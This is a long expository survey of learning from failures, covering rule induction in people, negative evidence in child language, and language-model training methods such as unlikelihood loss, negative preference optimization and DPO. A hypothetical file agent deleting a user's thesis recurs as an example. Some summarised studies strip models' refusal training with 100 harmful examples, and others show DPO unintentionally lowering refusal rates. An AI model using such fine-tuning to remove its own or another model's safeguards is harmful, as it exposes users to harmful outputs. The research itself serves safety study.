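Endress (2013), in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction*, argues that people often learn the most noticeable rule instead of the narrowest. Adults listened to groups of three spoken syllables in which the last two matched, such as "pu-li-li". They then chose whether spoken syllables in a different pattern or monkey calls in the same pattern were more like what they had heard. Most chose the speech, even though far fewer sequences fit the pattern than consist of speech. A control experiment showed that people could hear the pattern in monkey calls. The narrowest rule that fits the examples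 requires both speech and the pattern, and each option meets only one of these requirements, so the result doesn't refute the size principle. It does show that some features stand out much more than others, for reasons unrelated to size. If every failure in a log involves running `rm` without a backup, a learner might fix on the command and overlook the missing backup.

People also draw conclusions about actions that no rule mentions. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was permitted, while those who learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Given one of each, they still tended to treat unmentioned actions as permitted, though less so if the action might be harmful. Inferring permission from a list of prohibitions is reasonable if a teacher chose the examples to be informative, since a teacher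 who wanted to forbid nearly everything would find it easier to list what was allowed. An incident log doesn't justify the same inference, because nobody chose the incidents to show where the prohibition ends.

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that people can ask what a rule is for. Someone who realizes the file agent's rule exists to protect irreplaceable work can see that it should also stop another program from erasing the thesis, without seeing a failure of that kind. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, and that adults often change their moral views when they notice an inconsistency. The size principle doesn't include reasoning about purpose or inconsistency. Knowing a rule's purpose could let a learner generalize much further from the same five failures, but unless somebody states the purpose, the learner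 has to infer it from those failures too.

### Whether children get corrections, and use them

Unlike a developer with a log of failures, children learning their first language hear many grammatical sentences and very few that are labeled ungrammatical. They still make mistakes such as "Mom laughed the baby", but eventually stop. Gold's theorem made this seem puzzling, and researchers have argued for decades about whether corrections help explain it.

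Linguists call corrections *direct negative evidence*. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' explicit corrections were rare and inconsistent. Corrections can also fail when parents do give them. The psychologist David McNeill described a child who kept saying "Nobody don't like me" while the mother repeatedly supplied "Nobody likes me". The child eventually said "Nobody don't likes me", adding the "s" but keeping the double negative.

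Parents more often rephrase a child's faulty sentence correctly than say it was wrong, which gives the child an error paired with its correction. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued in 2003 that these reformulations are a usable form of negative evidence. They found that children pay attention to the reformulations, either accepting the new version or objecting if the parent has misunderstood.

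Gary Marcus had argued in 1993 that this kind of feedback is too weak and inconsistent. He estimated that a child would need feedback on the same sentence 85 times to eliminate it, and children don't repeat their mistakes that often. The number is so high because each rephrasing is weak evidence of an error. If parents rephrased 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 10% of grammatical ones, for example, one rephrasing would only double the odds that the sentence was wrong. A child could need fewer repetitions by combining feedback on similar sentences, but would first have to work out which similarities matter.

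In experiments, children produced more grammatical sentences when adults responded to their errors with reformulations or other implicit corrections. But a child who couldn't speak, and so made no errors that adults could correct, still learned to understand grammar. Corrections therefore seem helpful but not necessary, at least for comprehension.

### When absence counts as evidence

A child might also learn from what people never say, which linguists call *indirect negative evidence*. Suppose that a verb that can take an object has one in 5% of its uses. If "disappear" were such a verb, the chance of hearing it 100 times without an object would be 0.6%, so a child who does has good reason to think that it can't take one. If the child has heard "vanish" only ten times, the chance is 60%, so the absence of an object means little. Children do reject "We want to disappear our heads" but are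 less sure about the same sentence with "vanish". The inference works only if the child would have heard the missing sentences had they been allowed.

Linguists disagree about which absences teach people that a form is not allowed. According to *entrenchment*, every ordinary use of "laugh" is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby". According to *preemption*, the evidence comes mainly from sentences such as "Mom made the baby laugh", where the speaker could have used the shorter form if it were allowed. These theories are hard to separate in studies of natural speech, because any sentence that a learner could use for preemption could also be used for entrenchment. In experiments with artificial languages, Anna Samara and colleagues found in 2025 that adults and children used preemption but not entrenchment.

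Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, ran an experiment that nobody could run on children. They trained small language models (115 million parameters each) on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For "laugh" and five other verbs, they trained some models without sentences like "made the baby laugh" and others without an equal number of other sentences containing the verb. They then measured the probability each model assigned to errors such as "Tommy laughed Mary".

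Models trained on all the conversations had learned to prefer the correct form. But removing the "made the baby laugh" sentences made the error less probable for most of the verbs, whereas preemption predicts that it would become more probable. The models seem to have treated the correct form as evidence *for* the error. This is a natural mistake, because many verbs allow both forms, such as "Dad made the water boil" and "Dad boiled the water". When Wang and colleagues checked the models just before and after they trained on a "made the baby laugh" sentence, the probabilities of the correct form and the error tended to rise or fall together. Removing all 7,452 sentences of this type, for every verb, did generally make the error more probable, but the effect was weak.

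Guo, Wu and Yiu had reported strong preemption in language models earlier in 2026. They measured how much more probable the correct sentence was than the error, but that gap can widen even as the error becomes more probable, if the correct sentence gains more. Wang and colleagues found this with three of their six verbs. A developer who tracks only a model's preference for good behavior over bad could therefore miss an increase in the bad behavior.

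The experiment covers one type of error in small models that learned from text alone, and they saw little evidence for some verbs. "Smile", for example, appeared in only 15 sentences of the "made the baby smile" type. Larger models, or models with more information about what the speaker meant, may handle such evidence better. The result still matters for a developer who trains a model only on corrected behavior and hopes that each correction will displace the failure. These models learned that the correct form and the error were related, but mostly failed to learn that one ruled out the other.

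## Training a language model to make failures less likely

A developer with a log of failures can train the model to give each one a lower probability, rather than hoping that correct examples will displace them. This is easy to do, but it is much harder to control which outputs become more probable instead.

### The unlikelihood penalty

Ordinary training minimizes −log p for each token in the data, which makes that token more probable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss that does the reverse for an unwanted token c:

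loss = −log(1 − p_c)

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model always chose the most probable next token, an average of 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. A program can detect repeats, so the researchers could label as many failures as they needed, including ones the model had just produced. Fewer than 1,500 training updates on the model's own output substantially reduced the repetition.

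A language model gives each possible next token i a score a_i, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(a_i) / (sum of exp(a_j) over all tokens j)

The slope of p_c is p_c(1 − p_c) with respect to its own logit and −p_c·p_i with respect to another token's logit. The slope of the loss with respect to p_c is 1/(1 − p_c). Multiplying these gives the gradient, and a training step of size s moves the logits against it:

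- the unwanted token's logit changes by −s·p_c
- every other token's logit changes by +s·p_c·p_i/(1 − p_c)

The fraction p_i/(1 − p_c) is token i's share of the probability assigned to tokens other than c. So the other tokens' logits together gain exactly what the unwanted token's logit loses, and each gains in proportion to its token's probability before the update.

Suppose the file agent is choosing its next step, and each option is a single token. The log contains failures with `rm`, so the developer penalizes `rm`. The command `unlink` would delete the same file but isn't in the log.

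| | Before | Change in logit (s = 1) | After one step | Once `rm` is down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 60% | −0.60 | 36% | 1% |
| `unlink` | 30% | +0.45 | 51% | 95% |
| Ask the user | 10% | +0.15 | 13% | 4% |

The last column assumes many small steps. Dividing the logits proportionally does not divide the probability proportionally, because probability depends exponentially on the logit. At first `unlink` is three times as probable as asking, and by the end 24 times. The probability of asking rises a little, then falls below where it started. Although the penalty worked exactly as designed, the chance that the agent deletes the file has risen from 90% to 96%.

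The penalty contains no information about what the agent should do instead, so Welleck and colleagues also added the ordinary loss for the token that should have come next. If that token is "ask the user", the first step raises its probability from 10% to 35%, compared with 13% under the penalty alone. The logit of `unlink` still rises slightly on that step, but it starts to fall once the probability of `rm` drops below 50%. The added loss requires a correction for each failure, which a log of complaints may not include.

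### Penalties that fade and penalties that don't

A simpler method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by minimizing log p_c. Each step changes the unwanted token's logit by −s(1 − p_c) and every other logit by +s·p_i. The unlikelihood step is this step multiplied by p_c/(1 − p_c), so it has the same direction. In the three-token example, small steps of either kind would take the model through the same sequence of probabilities. But as the failure becomes rare, the unlikelihood steps shrink while the gradient ascent steps grow.

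Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a penalty that fades in a different way. If p0 is the failure's probability before training, the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p0)^β)

Negative preference optimization multiplies the gradient ascent step by 2p^β/(p^β + p0^β), where p is the model's current probability of producing the failure and p0 is its probability before this training. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero as the failure becomes less likely. A larger β makes it shrink faster, and as β approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

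| Penalty | Downward push on `rm` at 60% | Downward push on `rm` at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Negative preference optimization (β = 1) | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Once the probability of `rm` is down to 1%, one more gradient ascent step of size 1 would cut the probability of asking from 4% to 1.7%, while an unlikelihood step would barely change it. In a real network the damage can spread much further, because the same weights produce the model's behavior in every other situation.

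Zhang and colleagues tested these penalties on *unlearning*, making a model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. They took a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned invented facts about 200 fictitious authors and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test detected no difference between the model's behavior on those authors and that of a model that had never learned about them. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. At 10%, only negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the test and preserved most of the model's abilities.

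The ordinary training also helped the model forget, unless it was weighted too heavily. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the general form of an answer, so that the penalty removes only the facts. A developer could use permitted examples for the same purpose. But this test covers a fixed list of items that the model has already seen, so it can't show whether a penalty would reduce failures that aren't on the list.

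### Early experiments on dialogue

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) tested failures that were not on its training list. He and Glass trained small chat models on three collections of dialogue and wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid". For each reply, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the model give it at least as high a probability, word for word, as the model typically gave to real replies. When the search succeeded, which they called a hit, they used gradient ascent to make the reply less likely until it no longer counted as a hit. They alternated these steps with ordinary training on real conversations.

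They then ran the search on 500 other malicious replies that the model had not trained on. They also repeated the experiment with longer training lists, which added machine-made paraphrases of the original 500 training replies.

| Hit rate on held-out replies | Before | 500 trained | 1,000 trained | 2,500 trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
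| OpenSubtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The penalty affected more than the listed sentences. On Switchboard, training on the original 500 sentences cut their hit rate from 27.8% to 3.8%, but only halved the rate for held-out ones. The held-out replies were also close to the listed ones ("you are so stupid", for example), so the penalty generalized to new wordings of the same insults. A low hit rate doesn't prove that no input would produce these replies, because the search may have missed some.

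Penalizing malicious replies sometimes also made the model give low probabilities to "you", "I" and "are" in normal conversation, because these words appeared in so many of those replies. This happened especially when ordinary training had little weight. To fix it, He and Glass exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty, so in "I hate you" they penalized only "hate".

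The end-of-sentence marker caused more trouble when He and Glass used the same method to discourage overused replies like "I don't know". Every penalized reply ended with the marker, so the model became less likely to end its sentences and produced long, ungrammatical ones. Removing the marker's penalty made replies extremely short, so they reduced the penalty to a tenth instead. On Switchboard, the most common reply then fell from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%.

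The failures share a feature unrelated to why they are wrong, as in the log where every deleted file was more than a day old. He and Glass checked for lasting damage by measuring how well the model still predicted ordinary conversation, which changed little in most runs. But this measure is an average, so it could easily hide a drop in the probability of the few harmless sentences that resemble malicious ones.

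In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the unlikelihood penalty to contradictions. They took pairs of statements already labeled consistent or contradictory, used the ordinary loss for the consistent ones, and penalized every token of the contradictory ones. They report that this made the model more consistent.

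Li and colleagues' tests on repetition show how reducing one failure can increase another. A model that held conversations based on encyclopedia text copied 44% of its word sequences from the text or the earlier conversation, compared with 16% for people. Penalizing the copying reduced this to 23%, but repetition within the model's own replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalizing both reduced copying only to 31%, but brought repetition down to 0.9%. A developer who measured only copying wouldn't have noticed the increase in repetition, and so wouldn't have known to add the second penalty.

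Two methods from 2022 were designed to control what replaces a failure. DIRECTOR gives the language model a second output that estimates, for each possible next token, whether it would lead to unwanted text. The model learns to make this estimate from labeled good and bad examples, and combines it with the ordinary probability when generating text. The CRINGE loss compares each token of a failure with another token drawn from the model's most probable choices, and raises the probability of the drawn token relative to that of the failure token. This gives the model a specific alternative, but nobody checks whether the alternative is acceptable. In the file example, the alternative would usually be `unlink`.

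### When preferring a refusal leads to fewer refusals

A developer who has corrections as well as failures can use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Write p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and add a zero for their values before training. The loss is

−log σ(β log(p₊/p₊0) − β log(p₋/p₋0)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

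Leaving out the preferred response turns this into negative preference optimization, apart from a constant factor.

The loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose both start at 10%, and training takes the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred response is now 50 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss is much lower. But the preferred response is half as probable as before, and 14.9 percentage points have gone to responses the developer never looked at. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

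They produced it in a very simple setting, by training models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and called for a one-word answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because other spellings of "yes" replaced it.

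If each logit were a separate number that training could adjust, this would not happen. The step would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the others alone. In a real model, though, logits depend on a shared internal state, which the model compares with a stored list of numbers for each word. Imagine that each list has a single entry, for how strongly the word negates: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". To prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between them, 2 − 3 = −1, which is toward less negation. The logits then change by −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also adjusts the stored numbers, which helps "No" and can offset this effect.)

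Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than one that complied. If both refused or both complied, a separate scoring model ranked them. Training instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

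In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The rejected response in those pairs wasn't a failure, and penalizing it made refusing less probable. But refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied, so that can't be the full explanation. The problem seems to be pairs in which both responses do the same thing, whether that is refusing or complying.

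To find these pairs, they developed the *CHES score*, which measures how similar two responses are inside the model. It is calculated by adding up the model's internal states over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, where scores varied between groups, and the preferred responses fell further in probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

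Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

These results complicate the case for training on near misses. If the model's internal states are nearly the same for a near miss and its correction, training on the pair can make both responses less probable and some third response more probable. The danger seems to come mainly from similar internal states rather than similar wording. Two responses that delete files with similar names could be a safe pair to train on if the model represents one file as the user's thesis and the other as a temporary file.

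### Penalizing what the model would rarely do

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem called the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, gradient ascent on one output always raises the probability of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs often become less likely. The effect is stronger when the penalized output is already rare and when the model strongly favors one answer, which is common after pretraining. The gradient ascent step that cut the chance of asking from 4% to 1.7% is an example.

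DPO has the same problem, even though it also raises the probability of the preferred response, because it raises that response only in its own context. Once the two responses diverge, the rest of the rejected response follows different text, and no preferred token there offsets the penalty. The probability taken from the rejected tokens goes to whatever the model already favored at that point.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two standard datasets. During DPO, every response they tracked became less probable, including the preferred one and rewordings of it. They also tracked sequences made up of the model's most probable token at each position. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight rounds of training, making them about e^50 times as probable. Ren and Sutherland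 suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

The same experiment offers some evidence that penalizing one response also makes similar responses less likely. Rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred ones, though none of the rewordings appeared in training.

The source of the failures matters to a developer because penalizing commands that the current model would almost never use causes the most squeezing. A log from last year's agent or another company's product may be full of such commands, whereas failures that the current model has just produced were fairly likely to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images and text, similarly attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from good ones. DPO reduces its push on such pairs, but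 often not by enough.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. Before DPO, a model prepared this way won 47% of comparisons against one prepared in the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four rounds of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The method makes sense for ordinary chat data, where the rejected response is often a reasonable answer. It would be much riskier to first train a file agent to imitate deleting a thesis, because preventing that deletion would then depend entirely on DPO undoing the earlier training.

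Other remedies leave the failures out of the imitation stage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimization method that favors flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and uses a score to identify tokens likely to do harm before the model trains on them.

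### Learning from wrong answers only

A penalty alone can work surprisingly well, given all these side effects. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem eight times. One version of the training only penalized wrong attempts, and another only rewarded right ones. For comparison, the team also used PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from both right and wrong attempts.

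They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems from the same collection (MATH) and from a harder competition (AIME 2025):

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
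| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO (both) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

Penalties alone did nearly as well on MATH as the methods that also used rewards when the model had one attempt, and better when it had 256. Rewards alone reduced the variety of the model's solutions so much that it eventually solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. When Zhu and colleagues kept the rewards at a tenth of their normal strength, the model matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and solved 96.7% with 256.

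With unlimited samples, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones would push the model in exactly the same direction. The probabilities of right and wrong answers to any problem add up to 1, so reducing the total for wrong answers increases the total for right ones. The difference between the two methods must come from practical details, above all from learning from eight attempts at a time. Once the model gets a problem right on every attempt, the penalties stop, but the rewards continue to favor whichever correct solutions happened to come up, at the expense of other correct ones.

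Zhu and colleagues' explanation for why penalties worked follows from the arithmetic of the three-token example. A penalized token's probability goes mainly to alternatives that were already likely. The penalty failed for the file agent because the most likely alternative was `unlink`. If asking had started at 30% and `unlink` at 10%, the same penalty would have raised asking to 95%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved most MATH problems on the first attempt, so a right answer was often the most likely alternative to a wrong one.

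The results were clearer for the second model, Qwen3-4B. It can reason at length before answering, and in that mode it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, while rewards alone did not improve it. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had, and Zhu and colleagues agree that the method refines existing knowledge instead of adding new behavior.

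This experiment also differs greatly from learning from a log, because the program checked every new attempt. When the model replaced one wrong answer with another, the program penalized the new one as soon as it came up. A file agent trained this way would be penalized for `unlink` too. There were also many failures to learn from. Each pass through the problems produced 60,000 attempts, so if a third were wrong, the model would learn from 20,000.

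Later work has looked at which wrong answers are most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and uses them to improve the model that solves problems. It also cites a study of likelihood ratios in which models learned far more from near misses than from random errors. This fits the analysis of penalties, since penalizing a wrong answer shifts its probability to other answers, and an answer the model would never give has little probability to shift. These findings don't show that penalties alone would work for other models or for tasks without an answer key. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

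### When a penalty is enough

How good the model has to be before training depends on whether anyone labels its new behavior during training. If a checker penalizes every kind of failure as it appears, acceptable responses need some probability at the start, but they don't have to be the most likely alternative. If their total probability is P, the average push toward them is proportional to P(1 − P). At P = 0.1%, that push is 250 times weaker than at 50%, so training would make almost no progress.

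When the log of failures is fixed, a penalty generally works only if an acceptable response is the most likely alternative in each situation where the penalty applies. Otherwise the model may replace the logged failure with one that isn't in the log. The penalty also has to weaken as the failure becomes rare and apply to the part of the behavior that makes it wrong. Ordinary training on permitted examples helps with both, as the experiments on dialogue and unlearning show, but the developer is then no longer relying on a penalty alone.

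A developer can check the most important of these conditions before training by putting the current model back into each logged situation, blocking the command that caused the failure, and sampling what it does instead. If it usually asks the user, a penalty will probably help. If it usually finds another way to delete the file, the developer needs to add corrections or label the new failures too.

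## Experiments on how many failures are needed, and which kind

A developer can also use a log of failures by training one model to imitate them and then avoiding anything to which that model assigns a high probability. This method doesn't have the side effects of penalties because no training step lowers a failure's probability. It also lets researchers vary the number and kind of failures while keeping everything else the same.

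### One model for right answers and one for wrong ones

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tried this on multiple-choice questions. They started from a pretrained language model, Mistral-7B, and trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change what a model does while its own weights stay fixed. One adapter learned to predict right answers and the other learned to predict wrong ones, both with the ordinary loss. For a new question, they scored each option a as

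score(a) = log p₊(a) − log p₋(a)

where p₊ is the probability from the right-answer adapter and p₋ the probability from the wrong-answer adapter. The option with the highest score wins. One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. Suppose the right-answer adapter gives "salt water" 30% and "table salt" 20%, so on its own it would get the question wrong. If the wrong-answer adapter gives them 45% and 10%, the ratios are 0.67 and 2, and "table salt" wins.

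The main experiment used ARC, a collection of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. For each training question, Hamdan and Yuret picked one wrong option at random. They also used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the sensible ending to a short passage.

| Test and model | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
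| ARC, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| HellaSwag, Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

The improvement came suddenly, mostly between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. But each adapter trained on each example only once, in batches of eight, so 64 examples meant eight training steps and 128 meant sixteen. The jump may partly reflect how many steps an adapter needs before it has any effect, rather than how many different failures it needs. Training repeatedly on the same 16 wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

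Hamdan and Yuret then dropped the right answers altogether and used the original model in place of the right-answer adapter. The learning curve was similar, and accuracy was still well above that of a model trained only on right answers. This looks like failures-only learning, but it is closer to PU learning. Before fine-tuning, the model predicts answers of every kind, right and wrong, so its pretraining text does the job of the unlabeled records. Bayes' rule gives

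p(a) / p(a | wrong) = p(wrong) / p(wrong | a)

If both probabilities are accurate, the option with the highest ratio is the one least likely to be wrong.

The method selects among answers that have already been written. Hamdan and Yuret say that having two adapters makes it hard to generate text, probably in part because a ratio can be high for nonsense to which both adapters assign extremely low probability. They suggest using the method to check candidate answers. A file agent could use it to rank proposed actions, but the top-ranked action will still delete the thesis if every proposed action does.

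### Whether the model already knew

A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed to answer a thousand other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had those facts and that the wrong answers brought them out. They connect this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes as the view that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that later training only teaches them which formats to use. Some critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will level off after very little training, which is roughly what happened on ARC.

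The test's scoring method also supports their reading. It compares how probable each of the four options is as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the options together, so a model can know the answer and still lose the point because another option is a more common phrase. The starting score of 60% therefore probably understates what Mistral knew.

However, wrong options may also share features that give them away, which is a serious problem for HellaSwag. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used the original GPT to generate wrong endings and kept the ones that other models had trouble detecting. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) calls the original GPT largely inferior to current models. The right endings came from existing video descriptions and how-to guides. An adapter trained on the wrong endings could therefore learn to recognize an old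 language model's style and score highly without any common sense.

ARC is better evidence because its questions come from school exams. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice tests and found fewer flaws in exams written by educators than in tests made by machines or crowdworkers. But it also points out that language models can beat chance on such tests by reading only the options. Hamdan and Yuret could have checked for this by training and testing both adapters with the questions removed. If accuracy had stayed high, the model would have been learning the style of wrong options from the wrong answers.

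An experiment on refusals makes a stronger case that a few examples can bring out something a model has already learned. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took models that already refused most harmful requests and undid that training with 100 harmful examples. They then trained each damaged model on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. These are the shares of harmful test requests that the models complied with:

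| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Mistral was the least safe model at the start and again after the repair. If the single example had taught the prohibition from scratch, we would have no reason to expect each model to end up near its own starting point. The weight changes from this example also pointed in directions similar to the average over 256 safety examples.

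An algorithm chose the example from those 256 candidates by checking which would bring the damaged model closest to the original. But the choice mattered less than one might expect. A single refusal cut a damaged Llama-2 model's compliance from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on which of about ten topics it covered. One example can apparently restore a prohibition, but this is weak evidence of how many it takes to teach a new one.

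### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other ARC questions. Unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a chemistry question, worked least well but still brought accuracy to 70%. Wrong answers added 15 points to the model trained on right answers. About four of those points could come from unrelated text, while the other 11 required failures that were close to being right. An adapter trained on unrelated text may learn to ignore the question, and dividing by its probabilities would then remove the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere.

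They trace this idea to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 thesis at MIT introduced the near miss. Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. After it was given an arch, it might be given the same blocks with the uprights touching, labeled as not an arch. Because only one thing had changed, the program could infer that the uprights of an arch must not touch.

The same reasoning applies to the file agent. With the closure algorithm, a new failure could remove a condition that didn't matter, but failures alone could never prove that a condition did matter. A single permitted deletion that differs from a logged failure only in having a backup proves that the missing backup was essential.

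Winston's near misses differed from the real thing in one known respect, whereas Hamdan and Yuret's were wrong options that sounded plausible. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tested plausibility in models that write their own answers, using direct preference optimization on three models that had already had reinforcement learning in mathematics. Training with plausible wrong solutions raised the models' average scores over seven tests by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points, while training with wrong solutions from ordinary sampling lowered them by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points. (These figures are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's own averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Its abstract reports a larger average gain, of 2.03%.) The gains are small enough to be noise, but the drops are clearer evidence that a poor choice of failures can do harm.

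A failed attempt usually contains good steps as well as bad ones. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding wrong solutions to the right ones in ordinary fine-tuning improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problems, which they attribute partly to the valid steps in those solutions. But *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trained three models to imitate wrong solutions after reinforcement learning, and all three got worse on average. If a log marked where each attempt went wrong, training would not have to treat the whole attempt as good or bad.

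Near misses can also make a model worse at its main job. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) studied models that search for relevant text. The training data combined 100,000 ordinary examples with about 24,000 near misses, pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning because of a negation, a change in word order or a different spatial relation. After this training, the models generalized less well. A file agent trained mostly on cases decided by one small detail might similarly become worse at ordinary cases.

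### Showing mistakes without explaining them

A developer can also put failures in the prompt, without any training. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models eight worked mathematics problems and then a new task. One prompt contained only right answers. A second contained a wrong answer to each problem, an explanation of the error, and the right answer. A third omitted the explanations but kept both the wrong and right answers.

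The third prompt did best, beating the one with explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and right answers alone in 85%. On new problems, though, the average gain was only 1.6 points over right answers alone and 1.9 points over the prompt with explanations. The gains were larger when the models had to correct a wrong answer (4.4 and 2.2 points, respectively) or judge whether an answer was right (5.6 and 6.2).

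Wrong answers make a prompt longer, and the extra length alone could help. To check this, Alazraki and colleagues lengthened the right-answers prompt from eight problems to fourteen. The prompt with eight wrong and eight right answers still did better in over 80% of cases, so showing mistakes next to their corrections usually helped more than adding correct examples.

Alazraki and colleagues argue that explanations constrain the models too much. The models also seem able to work out what went wrong by themselves. People rated the models' own explanations of errors from 0 to 2. The average was 1.01 for models shown example explanations, 0.98 for those shown only wrong and right answers, and 0.68 for those shown only right answers. Every mistake in these prompts came with its correction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect mistakes would have without corrections.

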